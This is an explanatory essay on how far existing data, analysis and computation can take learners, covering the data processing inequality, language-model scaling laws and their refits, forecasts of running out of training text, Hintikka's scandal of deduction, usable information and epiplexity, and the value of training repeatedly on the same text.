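# Learning without new observations: how far existing data, analysis and simulation can carry people and machines

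## What does it mean to have used up the data in a domain?

Learning without new observations means improving by using material the learner, a person or a machine, already has. A student rereads lecture notes before an exam, a chess player goes back over old games, and a company trains a language model a second time on the same text. An observation is information that reaches the learner from outside, such as a measurement, a text or the result of an experiment. Internal processing is anything the learner does with what it already has, such as rereading, reasoning, simulating or making up practice problems. This matters to AI developers because the computing power they put into training multiplies every year, while the stock of human writing hardly grows. How much internal processing can add depends first on the kind of question the learner faces.

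Someone flips a coin 100 times and gets 60 heads. The best estimate of the coin's chance of heads is 0.60, with a standard error (the typical gap between such an estimate and the truth) of $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 100}$, or about 0.049. The true chance is probably between about 0.50 and 0.70, so 100 flips are barely enough to tell whether the coin is fair. Further study of the list of results will not narrow that range. If every flip has the same chance of heads and no flip affects another, the count of heads contains all the information the list has about the coin's bias, and dividing that count by 100 completes the analysis. The data processing inequality, from information theory, is a general theorem to this effect. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of flips, so halving it requires flipping the coin 300 more times, for a total of 400.

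Factoring 2,021 requires no measurements, because the number itself determines its factors. Someone who doesn't yet know them needs only some work or a better idea. Trying the primes in order gives 43 × 47 on the fourteenth attempt. Noticing that 2,021 is 4 less than 2,025, the square of 45, gives the same answer in one line of algebra, because $45^2 - 2^2 = (45-2)(45+2)$.

Factoring belongs to a rule-defined domain, like chess or mathematics, where the rules settle every answer and a learner could in principle compute it. The coin belongs to an empirical domain, like medicine, where answers depend on facts about the world that somebody has to observe. The rules fix the factors of a number several hundred digits long just as they fix those of 2,021, but finding them may take more computing than anyone has. Many real problems combine the two kinds of domain. A pharmacist can work out a safe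 dose from published tables, but somebody had to give the drug to patients before there were any tables.

Noise, poor coverage and unfinished analysis can each stop a learner from improving, and they can look the same if all one sees is a score that no longer rises. Noise is the problem when observations vary by chance and there are too few of them to average the chance out, as with the 100 flips. Coverage is poor when the data do not contain the situations on which the learner will be tested. A thousand flips of one coin, for example, leave a second coin's bias unknown. The learner may also have missed something in the data it already has. Suppose the 60 heads came as 40 in the first 50 flips and 20 in the last 50. Anyone who only counted heads would miss the evidence that somebody had probably swapped coins halfway through. Noise calls for more observations of the same kind, poor coverage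 calls for observations of a different kind, and unfinished analysis calls for no new observations.

### A formula for diminishing returns

Researchers have measured the value of extra data most closely in language models. A model here is a program that makes predictions, and a language model predicts how a text continues. Its parameters, often billions of adjustable numbers, determine what it predicts. Training adjusts those numbers until the predictions fit a body of examples. The model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about 0.8 of an English word. Loss measures how badly the model predicts, so lower is better. A loss of 1.7 per token means the model gives the token that actually comes next a probability of about 18%, on a geometric average.

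In work at the AI company DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a formula to the final losses:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because writers' word choices are not fully predictable. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the entropy of natural text. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and it shrinks as $N$ grows. The third is the loss added by limited training data. $A$, $B$, $a$ and $b$ are constants estimated from the experiments.

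The 2022 estimate of $b$ was 0.28. Doubling the data therefore multiplies the third term by $2^{-0.28}$, or 0.82, a cut of about 18%. The next doubling cuts what is left by another 18% but needs twice as much new text. Halving the term takes roughly twelve times the data. The coin's error follows the same kind of curve but falls faster, because its exponent is 0.5. Doubling the flips cuts the error by 29%, and quadrupling them halves it.

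If the data is fixed and the model grows without limit, the second term vanishes and the loss approaches $E + B/D^{b}$. This is the floor, the loss that a training method approaches on a fixed dataset as computing power grows without limit. The floor depends on the method as well as the dataset. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Pre-training under infinite compute* by training on the same text in several ways and arriving at different floors.

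The 2022 numbers are out of date. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a replication named after the best-known model in the original study, found that the published fit did not match the study's own results. The original team's fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding in the printed values added to the error. One symptom was an implausibly narrow margin of error on a quantity derived from the exponents. By the same square-root rule that applies to the coin, a margin that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs, and the team had probably done fewer than 500. The correction shows that the analysis of the existing data was unfinished. Without training any models, Besiroglu and colleagues read 240 data points off a published chart, refitted the formula, and got a data exponent of 0.37. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla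 Approach 2*, a study of fitting methods, refitted 217 of the runs and got values between 0.41 and 0.46, depending on the procedure.

| Fit | $E$ | $b$ | Cut in the data term when data double | Data term at 1.4 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.69 | 0.285 (printed as 0.28) | 18% | 0.14 |
| 2024 refit | 1.82 | 0.37 | 22% | 0.08 |
| 2026 refit | 1.83–1.91 | 0.41–0.46 | 25–27% | 0.04–0.05 |

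The last column shows how much of the loss unlimited further text could still remove, calculated by putting the Chinchilla model's 1.4 trillion training tokens into each fit. This amount shrinks by about two-thirds between the first fit and the last. Much of what looked like a shortage of data in 2022 looks like irreducible noise in the later fits, though all the fits use the same experiments. So no particular estimate of $E$ is very reliable. No model has reached a loss that low, and the estimates come from extrapolating a curve. They also depend on how parameters are counted. When Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, deliberately shifted every parameter count by a constant, the fitted $E$ ranged from 1.57 to 1.90, while the data term stayed within its margin of error. The practical advice held up much better. Schaeffer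 and colleagues confirmed that a given amount of computing produces the best results at about 20 training tokens per parameter.

The formula has two limits as a measure of how far data has been used up. It has no term for coverage, because the loss is an average over text of the same kind as the training text. A model could be close to $E$ on web pages and be of little use on hospital records. The data term also combines the effects of more text and more training. The models in the 2022 study were trained on each token only once, so a larger $D$ meant more of both. Hoffmann and colleagues likewise attribute the term to training for a finite number of steps on a sample. Their experiments could not separate the benefit of new text from the benefit of further training on old text.

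### How much text is left

The 2022 result gave developers a strong reason to want more text. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, and Gopher, another DeepMind model, was four times its size. Both used the same amount of computing, but Chinchilla performed better because it had trained on more than four times as much text. Developers were then advised to enlarge model and dataset in equal proportion. The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to model size times dataset size, so a developer with five times the computing should use about 2.2 times (the square root of 5) as much text.

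The computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI last updated on November 5, 2026. Kim and colleagues use a growth rate of 3% a year for web text. If both rates held for three years, computing would grow 125-fold and the text by about 9%.

The standard estimate of when demand for training text will reach the supply comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), also written at Epoch AI. They multiplied the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages, by some 7,000 bytes of plain text per page, at about four bytes to a token. Allowing for the uncertainty in each input, this gave a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Much of that text is junk, and they judged from experiments with filtered web text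 that developers could use between 10% and 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without much harm to performance. They then multiplied the figure by up to five, because training on the same text more than once can still improve a model. This gave an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

The largest datasets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, and dataset sizes had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, the thirtyfold gap between the largest datasets and the stock closes in just under four years. The full forecast, which also models the growth of computing, gives a median date of 2028 for using up the stock, with an 80% range from 2026 to 2032. The date is sensitive to how companies train their models. Many train a smaller model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model is cheaper to run. If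 they train at five times that ratio, the date moves to 2027, and at a hundred times, the stock would have run out in 2025.

In 2022 the same group expected high-quality text to run out by 2024, but the forecast has since moved later. Other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could do better than curated books and papers, which multiplied the estimated stock by five, and that training on the same text more than once did little harm, which multiplied it by another two to five. The estimate grew because people learned to use more of the existing text, and it could grow that way again.

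As of 2026, nobody outside the leading companies can check how close the limit is. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, still gives 2026 to 2032 as the likely range for reaching it. The report notes that leading researchers have publicly claimed that the pool of good human text is already exhausted, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose dataset sizes for several of their largest models. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has disclosed that it trained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens. The estimate of 300 trillion tokens counts repeated readings of the same text, and the filtered text behind it comes to between 50 and 200 trillion tokens. If DeepSeek's tokens are mostly distinct, one company may already be using a sizeable share of the total. The web is also filling with AI-generated text, which adds no new observations. AI systems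 have written more than half of newly published online content since January 2025, according to an analysis by the firm Graphite that Stanford HAI cites. The Decoder reported that DeepSeek filtered batches of automatically generated pages out of its training data.

All these figures cover only public text written by people, which leaves out private messages, company records, images and video. Text also records only what somebody has already seen or worked out. In a rule-defined domain, running out of text need not matter much, because a program can produce new mathematics problems and keep the answers that check out. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* sets out a dispute about empirical domains. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the governance institute GovAI, argues that much of the data needed to automate skilled work does not exist yet, because it sits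 in people's unrecorded know-how or depends on studies that nobody has run. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought expects large gains in data efficiency, meaning that a learner needs less data to reach a given level of performance. Human learning shows that such gains are possible, since a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours of practice, while the self-driving company Waymo needed many orders of magnitude more for its cars. Even the people who expect the fastest progress mostly accept that some questions will still take a long time to answer. For example, an AI system might have to wait 60 years for patients to grow old before it could find out which medicines slow ageing.

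## Can computation add information when nothing new is observed?

The data processing inequality is the reason why further study of 100 coin flips reveals nothing more about the coin. It relates three quantities. $W$ is a fact about the world that the learner wants to know, such as whether a patient is ill. $X$ is the data the learner has, such as a test result. $Y$ is anything the learner produces from $X$, such as a summary, a calculation or a trained model. The inequality is

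$$I(Y;W) \le I(X;W)$$

$I$ stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It comes from Claude Shannon's information theory and is measured in bits, where one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have an illness and a test gives the right result 90% of the time. Before the test, there is one bit of uncertainty about whether a patient is ill, and the result removes 0.53 bits of it on average. If a clerk copies the results and gets one in ten wrong, the copies are right 82% of the time and contain only 0.32 bits. Copying without errors preserves all 0.53 bits, but no way of copying or analysing the result can yield more.

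The proof counts the information that $X$ and $Y$ together carry about $W$ in two ways. The learner made $Y$ from $X$ without any further contact with $W$, so $Y$ adds nothing for someone who already has $X$, and the pair contains exactly $I(X;W)$. Someone who starts with $Y$ has $I(Y;W)$, and adding $X$ cannot reduce it. So $I(X;W)$ equals $I(Y;W)$ plus an amount that is never negative. That amount is zero when $Y$ keeps everything in $X$ that bears on $W$, as the count of heads does for the coin's bias. The learner may use random numbers to produce $Y$, but if the learner also consults a second source, that source is a new input, and the inequality then applies to both inputs together.

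Mutual information describes averages over things that could have turned out differently. For a single fixed object, such as a particular text or proof, mathematicians use Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs $x$. A million zeros have a very short program, while a list of a million coin flips almost certainly has none much shorter than the list. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the result that parallels the data processing inequality:

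$$K(f(x)) \le K(x) + K(f) + c$$

Here $f$ is any procedure a computer can carry out. One way to produce $f(x)$ is to run the shortest program for $x$ and pass its output to the program for $f$. The fixed constant $c$ covers the instructions that join the two programs. A program of a few lines can print the first billion digits of π, so by this measure those digits contain very little information, however long the program takes to run.

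Neither result takes time or effort into account. Both rule out getting new information about an outside fact $W$ from processing alone, but they leave open how much of the existing information a learner can use. The number 2,021 determines its factors, so in Shannon's sense there is no uncertainty about them even before anyone tries dividing it by a prime. In a rule-defined domain, then, the theory sets no limit on how much a learner can work out. That is why Finzi and colleagues treat AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman chess from the rules alone, as a puzzle for the classical theory.

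### The same puzzle in logic

Philosophers had met this problem in logic, where they often measure the information in a statement by the possibilities it excludes. "It will rain tomorrow" excludes a dry day tomorrow, while "it will rain tomorrow or it won't" excludes nothing and so contains no information. The premises of a valid deduction already exclude everything the conclusion excludes, so by this measure the conclusion never adds information. Anyone who accepts the axioms of geometry already has all the information in the theorems.

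Around 1970 the logician Jaakko Hintikka called this the "scandal of deduction". *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction* (D'Agostino and Floridi, 2008) reviews philosophers' answers. Carl Hempel answered that a theorem is new only psychologically, because we had not noticed that the axioms implied it. Hintikka thought this reduced logic to "merely psychological conditioning" (quoted in Duncombe, *The Scandal of Deduction and Aristotle's Method for Discovering Syllogisms*). The difficulty applies to computers too. *Two Puzzles About Computation* (2014) points out that the answer to a database query is a logical consequence of the stored records, yet people run queries because they don't know the answer.

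Hintikka's solution was to distinguish two kinds of information. Hintikka explains in *Complexity of information extraction in logical semantics* that some of the possibilities a statement seems to leave open are contradictory, but it takes logical inference to discover this. Depth information excludes these false possibilities from the start, so deduction can't increase it. Surface information includes them until somebody rules them out, so it grows as the reasoning proceeds. Surface information is always computable, but depth information isn't, because no procedure can settle every question in first-order logic, the logic of "all" and "some". In Hintikka's account, surface information grows through steps that introduce new individuals into an argument, much as a geometry proof may need a line that was not in the original figure.

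Critics replied that the distinction between surface and depth information covers too few deductions. In propositional logic, which deals only with "and", "or", "not" and "if", a finite truth table settles every question, so the two kinds of information are the same and all such reasoning counts as uninformative. D'Agostino and Floridi object that the table doubles in length with every additional basic statement, and has more than $10^{30}$ rows for 100 statements. Most computer scientists believe that no general method can avoid this kind of growth, though nobody has proved it. It is therefore odd to credit someone with information that nobody could extract in practice.

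D'Agostino and Floridi instead grade deductions by the temporary assumptions they require. Suppose Jack is looking at Anne and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, even though we don't know whether Anne is married. If she is, then she is a married person looking at George, and if she isn't, then Jack is a married person looking at her. D'Agostino and Floridi call the assumptions about Anne "virtual information", because the premises don't contain them. In their system, a deduction that needs no such assumptions is uninformative, and a computer can check it in a time that grows only as the square of the problem's size. Allowing more levels of assumptions within assumptions makes more conclusions provable but takes more computing time. *A depth-bounded approach to classical first-order logic* (D'Agostino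 and Larese, 2023) extends the approach beyond propositional logic.

This seems to me the wrong place to look for a single correct measure.

How much people learn from a deduction depends on how much reasoning they can do, so a useful measure of what they learn has to account for their reasoning ability as well as the premises.

### Information that a limited observer can use

Computer scientists have built such a measure for prediction. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, begin with a set $\mathcal{V}$ of the prediction methods available to an observer. The usable information, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, that $X$ provides about $W$ is

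$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to W) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(W) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(W \mid X)$$

$H_{\mathcal{V}}(W \mid X)$ is the lowest average loss that any method in $\mathcal{V}$ can reach when it predicts $W$ from $X$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(W)$ is the lowest average loss without $X$. The difference $H_{\mathcal{V}}(W) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(W \mid X)$ is never negative because the observer can always ignore $X$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible method, the difference equals Shannon's mutual information.

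For example, someone flips two fair coins and records the results, and $W$ is whether they match. An observer who can read only the first entry learns nothing about $W$, because a match is equally likely whether that coin landed heads or tails. If an assistant who has read both entries replaces the first with "match" or "differ", the same observer learns $W$. The record contains one bit of Shannon information about $W$ before and after the change, but the information usable by this observer rises from zero bits to one.

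Xu and colleagues use encryption as their example. In RSA, the public key determines the private key, so an observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt any message. In Shannon's sense, the encrypted text therefore contains as much information about the sender's plans as the original. But an observer with limited computing power can predict almost nothing from it until decryption makes the information usable. Similarly, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a neural network's internal representation can contain a great deal of information about an answer in a form too convoluted for the next stage to use.

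Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says there is no violation, because processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. The mathematics supports the second description, because the inequality is a theorem about $I$, and $I_{\mathcal{V}}$ is a different quantity that does not obey it.

Finzi and colleagues raise the more practical objection that $\mathcal{V}$ limits the computation used to make a prediction but not the computation used to find a good prediction method. A set of large neural networks might include one with the private key built into its weights, even though no feasible training would produce it. They also want to measure how much a model has learned, while $\mathcal{V}$-information only measures how well it can predict.

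### Separating structure from apparent randomness

Their own measure, epiplexity (from "epistemic complexity"), divides the information in a dataset into structure that a limited learner can pick up and a remainder that looks random to it. They consider every program $P$ that assigns probabilities to possible datasets and runs within a time limit $T$. Each program has a cost in two parts, its own length $|P|$ and the number of bits needed to record the data with the help of its predictions. The best program has the lowest total:

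$$P^* = \underset{P \in \mathcal{P}_T}{\arg\min}\; \{\, |P| + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)] \,\}$$

$\mathcal{P}_T$ is the set of programs that meet the time limit, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the datasets that could have arisen. The epiplexity $S_T(X)$ is the length of $P^*$, and the time-bounded entropy $H_T(X)$ is the average number of bits needed to encode the data using $P^*$. Adding a line to the program is worthwhile only if it shortens the encoded data by more bits than the line takes up.

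A long list of coin flips has high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, because a very short program ("every outcome is equally likely") predicts it as well as any other. A list that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either. Pseudorandom generators, which encryption software relies on, can stretch a random seed of 256 bits into a sequence of a million bits. The sequence has at most 256 bits of Shannon entropy, since the seed determines all of it. But no practical test can distinguish a good generator's output from coin flips, and Finzi and colleagues prove that its time-bounded entropy is close to the maximum. By that measure computation has added information, though the sequence contains nothing for the learner to learn.

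The proven result about structure is much weaker. Under certain standard cryptographic assumptions, there are datasets whose epiplexity grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their length, but logarithmic growth is very slow. The case that computation can produce large amounts of learnable structure therefore rests on experiments.

For these experiments Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from the loss curve, the record of how a model's loss falls during training:

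$$|P| \approx \sum_{i=0}^{M-1} \left( \log_2 \frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)} - \log_2 \frac{1}{P_M(Z_i)} \right)$$

$Z_i$ is a training example, $P_i$ is the model just before it trains on that example, and $P_M$ is the model after all $M$ examples. The sum is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. If the loss falls in a straight line from 10 bits per token to 3 over a million tokens, the area is 3.5 million bits, or about 440 kilobytes. If the loss never falls, or drops to its final level almost at once, the area is small. The researchers try different model sizes and amounts of training and keep the combination that needs the fewest bits in total.

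Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is not rigorous, because it subtracts one upper bound from another and the result need not be a bound. Their stricter method trains a second model on examples generated by the first and adds up the differences between the two models' predictions. It takes two to ten times as long and usually gives a figure several times smaller. The two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order, so the estimates are more reliable for comparing datasets than for measuring absolute amounts.

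Finzi and colleagues ran an experiment with cellular automata, rows of black and white cells that change step by step. A cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colour combinations, so eight bits are enough to specify any of the 256 possible rules. The researchers generated random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. Each dataset had 100 million tokens.

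| Rule | Behaviour | Loss during training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | Falls quickly, then levels off | Low | Low |
| 30 | Chaotic | Does not fall | Highest | Almost none |
| 54 | Complex, partly regular | Keeps falling slowly | Medium | High |

The three tasks are the same by Shannon's measure, because the first row and the rule leave no uncertainty about the last row. The three programs are also equally short and require the same amount of computation. But only rule 54 gave the models much to learn. Its rows contain small patterns that travel and collide in regular ways, and a model can use them to predict the result without calculating every step.

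In another experiment on rule 54, some models could work through the intermediate rows, while others predicted the final row directly. With little computing, the direct models did better, and their epiplexity at first rose as they got more computing. Past a certain point, the step-by-step models did better and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had learned the short rule itself. The weaker models had learned structure that made up for the computing they lacked. Some human knowledge plausibly does the same. For example, weather forecasters use the concept of a front because nobody can follow every molecule of air.

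Epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns, but Finzi and colleagues stress that a high value does not guarantee that the structure will be useful for a given task. They trained models on the same chess games in two formats, with the final position either after the moves or before them. Working out the moves from the final position is harder, and it produced higher loss and higher epiplexity. The models trained this way were clearly better at the new task of judging which side stood better and by how much, but they only matched the others on chess puzzles. Someone choosing training data would still have to test it on the task in question.

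### Does the ceiling still hold?

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, put the emphasis on the limit. They include the learner's background knowledge, $B$, among the inputs. In the symbols used above, their bound is

$$I(W;Y) \le I(W;X,B)$$

The right-hand side is a ceiling that stays fixed until a new observation arrives. More computing can bring the learner closer to it but never past it. To illustrate, they imagine a list of $n$ entries that are all 0 except for a single 1, which is equally likely to be anywhere. $W$ is the position of the 1. The full list settles the question, but a learner who has inspected only $m$ entries has, on average,

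$$\log_2 n - \frac{n-m}{n}\log_2(n-m)$$

bits of information about it. For a list of 1,024 entries the ceiling is 10 bits. Inspecting 256 entries gives 2.8 bits, inspecting 512 gives 5.5, and inspecting all of them gives 10. The list has not changed, only how much of it the learner has used.

Physicists work under both constraints. Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026), in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*, discuss data augmentation, in which researchers make extra training examples by altering existing ones. Rotated pictures of galaxies teach a network that orientation doesn't matter, but physicists already knew that, and the pictures add no new evidence about galaxies. A larger model also can't recover what a detector never recorded. If the detector's resolution leaves an uncertainty of 5%, using better analysis to cut the statistical error to 0.1% gains nothing. Grosso and colleagues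 also accept $\mathcal{V}$-information and epiplexity as descriptions of what real learners can extract, and they find no contradiction with these limits.

Rule 54 shows why the two accounts don't conflict: they give the same answer whether a learner works forwards or backwards. Given the rule and a starting row, a learner can work out every later row by computation alone. It can't always recover an earlier row this way, because under rule 54 an all-black row and an all-white row both become all white after one step. A learner that sees only the resulting white row can compute its possible predecessors, but it needs a record of the earlier row to know which of them occurred.

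Finzi and colleagues also find that if a model's loss follows the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted, the epiplexity of a fixed dataset levels off as computing grows, so finding more structure eventually requires more data. The level it reaches is proportional to the dataset's size raised to the power $1-b$, where $b$ is the data exponent. With the 2024 estimate of $b$, 0.37, doubling the dataset raises that level by about 55%.

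The two accounts answer different questions. Zenil and colleagues ask how much anyone could learn about a particular fact from the inputs. Finzi and colleagues ask how much structure a learner with limited time can extract from a dataset, whether or not that structure concerns any outside fact. Treating an answer to one question as an answer to the other leads to mistakes. For example, a model trained on output from rule 54 will learn a great deal of structure even if the system it is meant to describe follows rule 30. Grosso and colleagues warn of this problem with generative models, because training on examples from a wrong model amplifies its errors.

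More computing can still help, because a learner may be far below the ceiling. The ceiling is easy to calculate for a list of 1,024 entries, but nobody can calculate it for the causes of a disease given the whole medical literature. Zenil and colleagues themselves point out that the ceiling can't help anyone choose between methods, because it applies to every method.

The ceiling is also a poor guide to how useful an observation is. Someone who has an RSA public key gains no Shannon information from being told the private key, because the public key already determines it. But working out the private key would take more computing than anyone has, so in practice they can read the encrypted messages only if they are told it.

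## How much more can be learned by studying the same data longer?

A language model that goes through its training text once leaves much of the usable information unlearned, so a developer who is short of text can train on it again. Each full pass over a dataset is an epoch. Before 2023, most large language models trained for a single epoch, and some researchers advised against repeating text. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) measured how much additional epochs help. They trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 epochs.

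Their formula converts repeated text into an equivalent amount of new text, $D'$, which then takes the place of $D$ in the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues:

$$D' = U + U R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)$$

$U$ is the number of distinct tokens and $R$ is the number of passes after the first. The constant $R^*$ sets how quickly repeated text loses its value, and it was about 15 in the experiments.

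| Passes over the dataset | Worth in datasets of new text |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 64 | 15.8 |
| Endless | 16.0 |

The first few repeats of a text are nearly as good as new text for training a language model. In the largest test, a model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained on the same 44 billion tokens four times. Its final loss was only 0.5% higher than that of a same-sized model trained once on 178 billion distinct tokens. With just 100 million tokens, training a much larger model over repeated passes more than halved the loss, but took about 7,000 times as much computing as the usual single-pass recipe.

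### When repetition does harm

Another pass over the same data can make a model worse, which this formula does not allow for. The cause is overfitting, which means learning accidental details of the training examples that do not recur elsewhere. Suppose someone memorises a list of 100 flips of a fair coin and then predicts, with 99% confidence, that a new series will go the same way. On the old list, these predictions have a loss of about 0.01 bits per flip. On new flips, they are wrong half the time and the loss averages 3.3 bits, compared with 1 bit for someone who gives even odds. Researchers detect overfitting by measuring loss on held-out text, which the model has not trained on. All the model losses in this section are measured on held-out text.

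Muennighoff and colleagues had themselves seen overfitting in some of their long runs, such as those of 44 epochs, where the loss began to rise midway. They wrote that their formula did not model this. Kim and colleagues point out that Muennighoff's team left most of the overfitted runs out of its 2023 fit.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, keep those runs and add a penalty for overfitting. The simplest version of their formula is

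$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{(U(1+R))^{b}} + P R \frac{N}{U}$$

The third term counts repeated tokens as new, so it keeps shrinking with every pass. The last term grows with every pass, and it grows faster for a large model on a small dataset, because such a model can memorise more of the data. $P$ is a constant that depends on how the developer trains the model. Eventually the last term grows faster than the third term shrinks, and the loss starts to rise. In the experiments, each extra pass did more damage than the one before, and a longer version of the formula accounts for that.

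Lovelace and colleagues then trained models according to each formula. For 500 million distinct tokens and a fixed amount of computing, the 2023 formula gave 950 million parameters and seven passes, while theirs gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. The larger model reached a perplexity of 17.7, against 19.3 for the smaller one. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. So the 2023 advice to use extra computing mostly for more passes no longer looks right, at least when a large amount of computing is available.

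The most direct and most recent measurements come from Chai and Xiong's *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026). They trained models on repeated text and looked up how much new text would have given the same loss in a single pass. A token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a new one. After that, the value depended on the number of training tokens per parameter. Over eight epochs, repeated tokens were worth about 0.65 of new ones when the model trained on 300 tokens per parameter, and nothing when it trained on five. In about a quarter of the cases they could compare, repeated training left the model worse than one pass over the same text would have.

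When the dataset stayed the same, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about four for one with 2 billion. When the dataset grew along with the model, the best number hardly changed. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether large models tolerate less repetition, and much of the disagreement came from whether they kept the dataset fixed or enlarged it with the model. Repeating one part of the text several times before moving on to the next gave clearly worse results than going through the whole text each time.

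Repetition can help more in fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a small specialised dataset. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a larger gain from repeating long worked solutions to reasoning problems than from adding new ones.

### Getting more from 200 million tokens

Unlike Chai and Xiong, who kept one training recipe, Kim and colleagues changed the recipe and asked how much a model could learn from 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited computing. They first tried the standard approach of more passes and larger models, but this soon stopped improving the results. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, and the lowest loss they could reach this way was 3.75.

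Next they strengthened the regularization, which is anything that discourages a model from memorising. They used weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step. A parameter stays large only if many examples keep pushing it away from zero, so the effect of a quirk in one document tends to fade. The best setting for the two largest models was 3.2, roughly thirty times the usual 0.1. Lovelace and colleagues later found that a tenfold increase in weight decay cut their overfitting penalty by about 70%.

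With weight decay, learning rate and number of passes all tuned for each size, larger models did better again, and the losses followed a simple law:

$$L = \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43$$

$N$ is the number of parameters in billions. The second number, 3.43, is the floor for this method on this dataset. Because the exponent is close to 1, doubling the number of parameters roughly halves the model's distance from the floor.

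| Parameters | Loss given by the law | Distance from the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 3.78 | 0.35 |
| 300 million | 3.60 | 0.17 |
| 600 million | 3.51 | 0.08 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.47 | 0.04 |
| 10 billion | 3.43 | 0.005 |

Increasing the model from 150 million to 300 million parameters lowers the loss by about 0.18. Going from 1.4 billion to 10 billion lowers it by about 0.03, and all further growth combined lowers it by less than 0.01. The researchers trained only the first four sizes, so they fitted three constants to four points. When they repeated the procedure with different random seeds, the floor changed by no more than 0.02, which is small compared with the differences between methods.

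Instead of enlarging the model further, they then trained several models, each with 300 million parameters, on the same text. The models differed only in their random starting values and the order of the training text. Such a group is called an ensemble, and its prediction is an average of its members' predictions. As the number of members grows, the loss approaches a floor of 3.34. Three members were enough to get below 3.43, the loss that a single model would reach only at infinite size.

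Members of a large ensemble did better as a group when each trained for more epochs and with less weight decay than is best for a single model, even though each was then more overfitted. This lowered the floor to 3.27. The researchers then extrapolated to an unlimited number of members, each of unlimited size, and estimated a floor of 3.17. The standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match that. Since this estimate is an extrapolation built on other extrapolations, a safer figure is 3.75 times as much text, which is for the best ensemble they actually trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each.

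### Why the floor moved

The estimated floor fell from 3.43 to 3.17 even though the text stayed the same. Part of any floor comes from the text, which is never fully predictable and, at 200 million tokens, leaves a great deal out. Another part comes from training, which starts from random values and arrives at one of many possible models. A different start would have produced different mistakes.

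Averaging removes mistakes of that second sort. If three models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If all three make the same errors, voting changes nothing. If the training text never mentions a town, adding more models won't supply information about it. Kim and colleagues cite a theoretical account in which a single network tends to learn one of several useful cues. For instance, the adjectives in a film review might indicate the writer's opinion, and so might a comparison with another film. Networks that start differently may learn different cues, and the ensemble can use them all.

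The way the floors change with more text supports this explanation. The researchers repeated the work with up to 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a curve for each method. Extrapolated to unlimited text, all three curves level off at nearly the same loss, between 1.89 and 1.96. So the methods seem to share a limit that comes from the language itself, and differ in how much text they need to get near it. These results don't violate the data processing inequality, since every member of an ensemble is trained on the same text.

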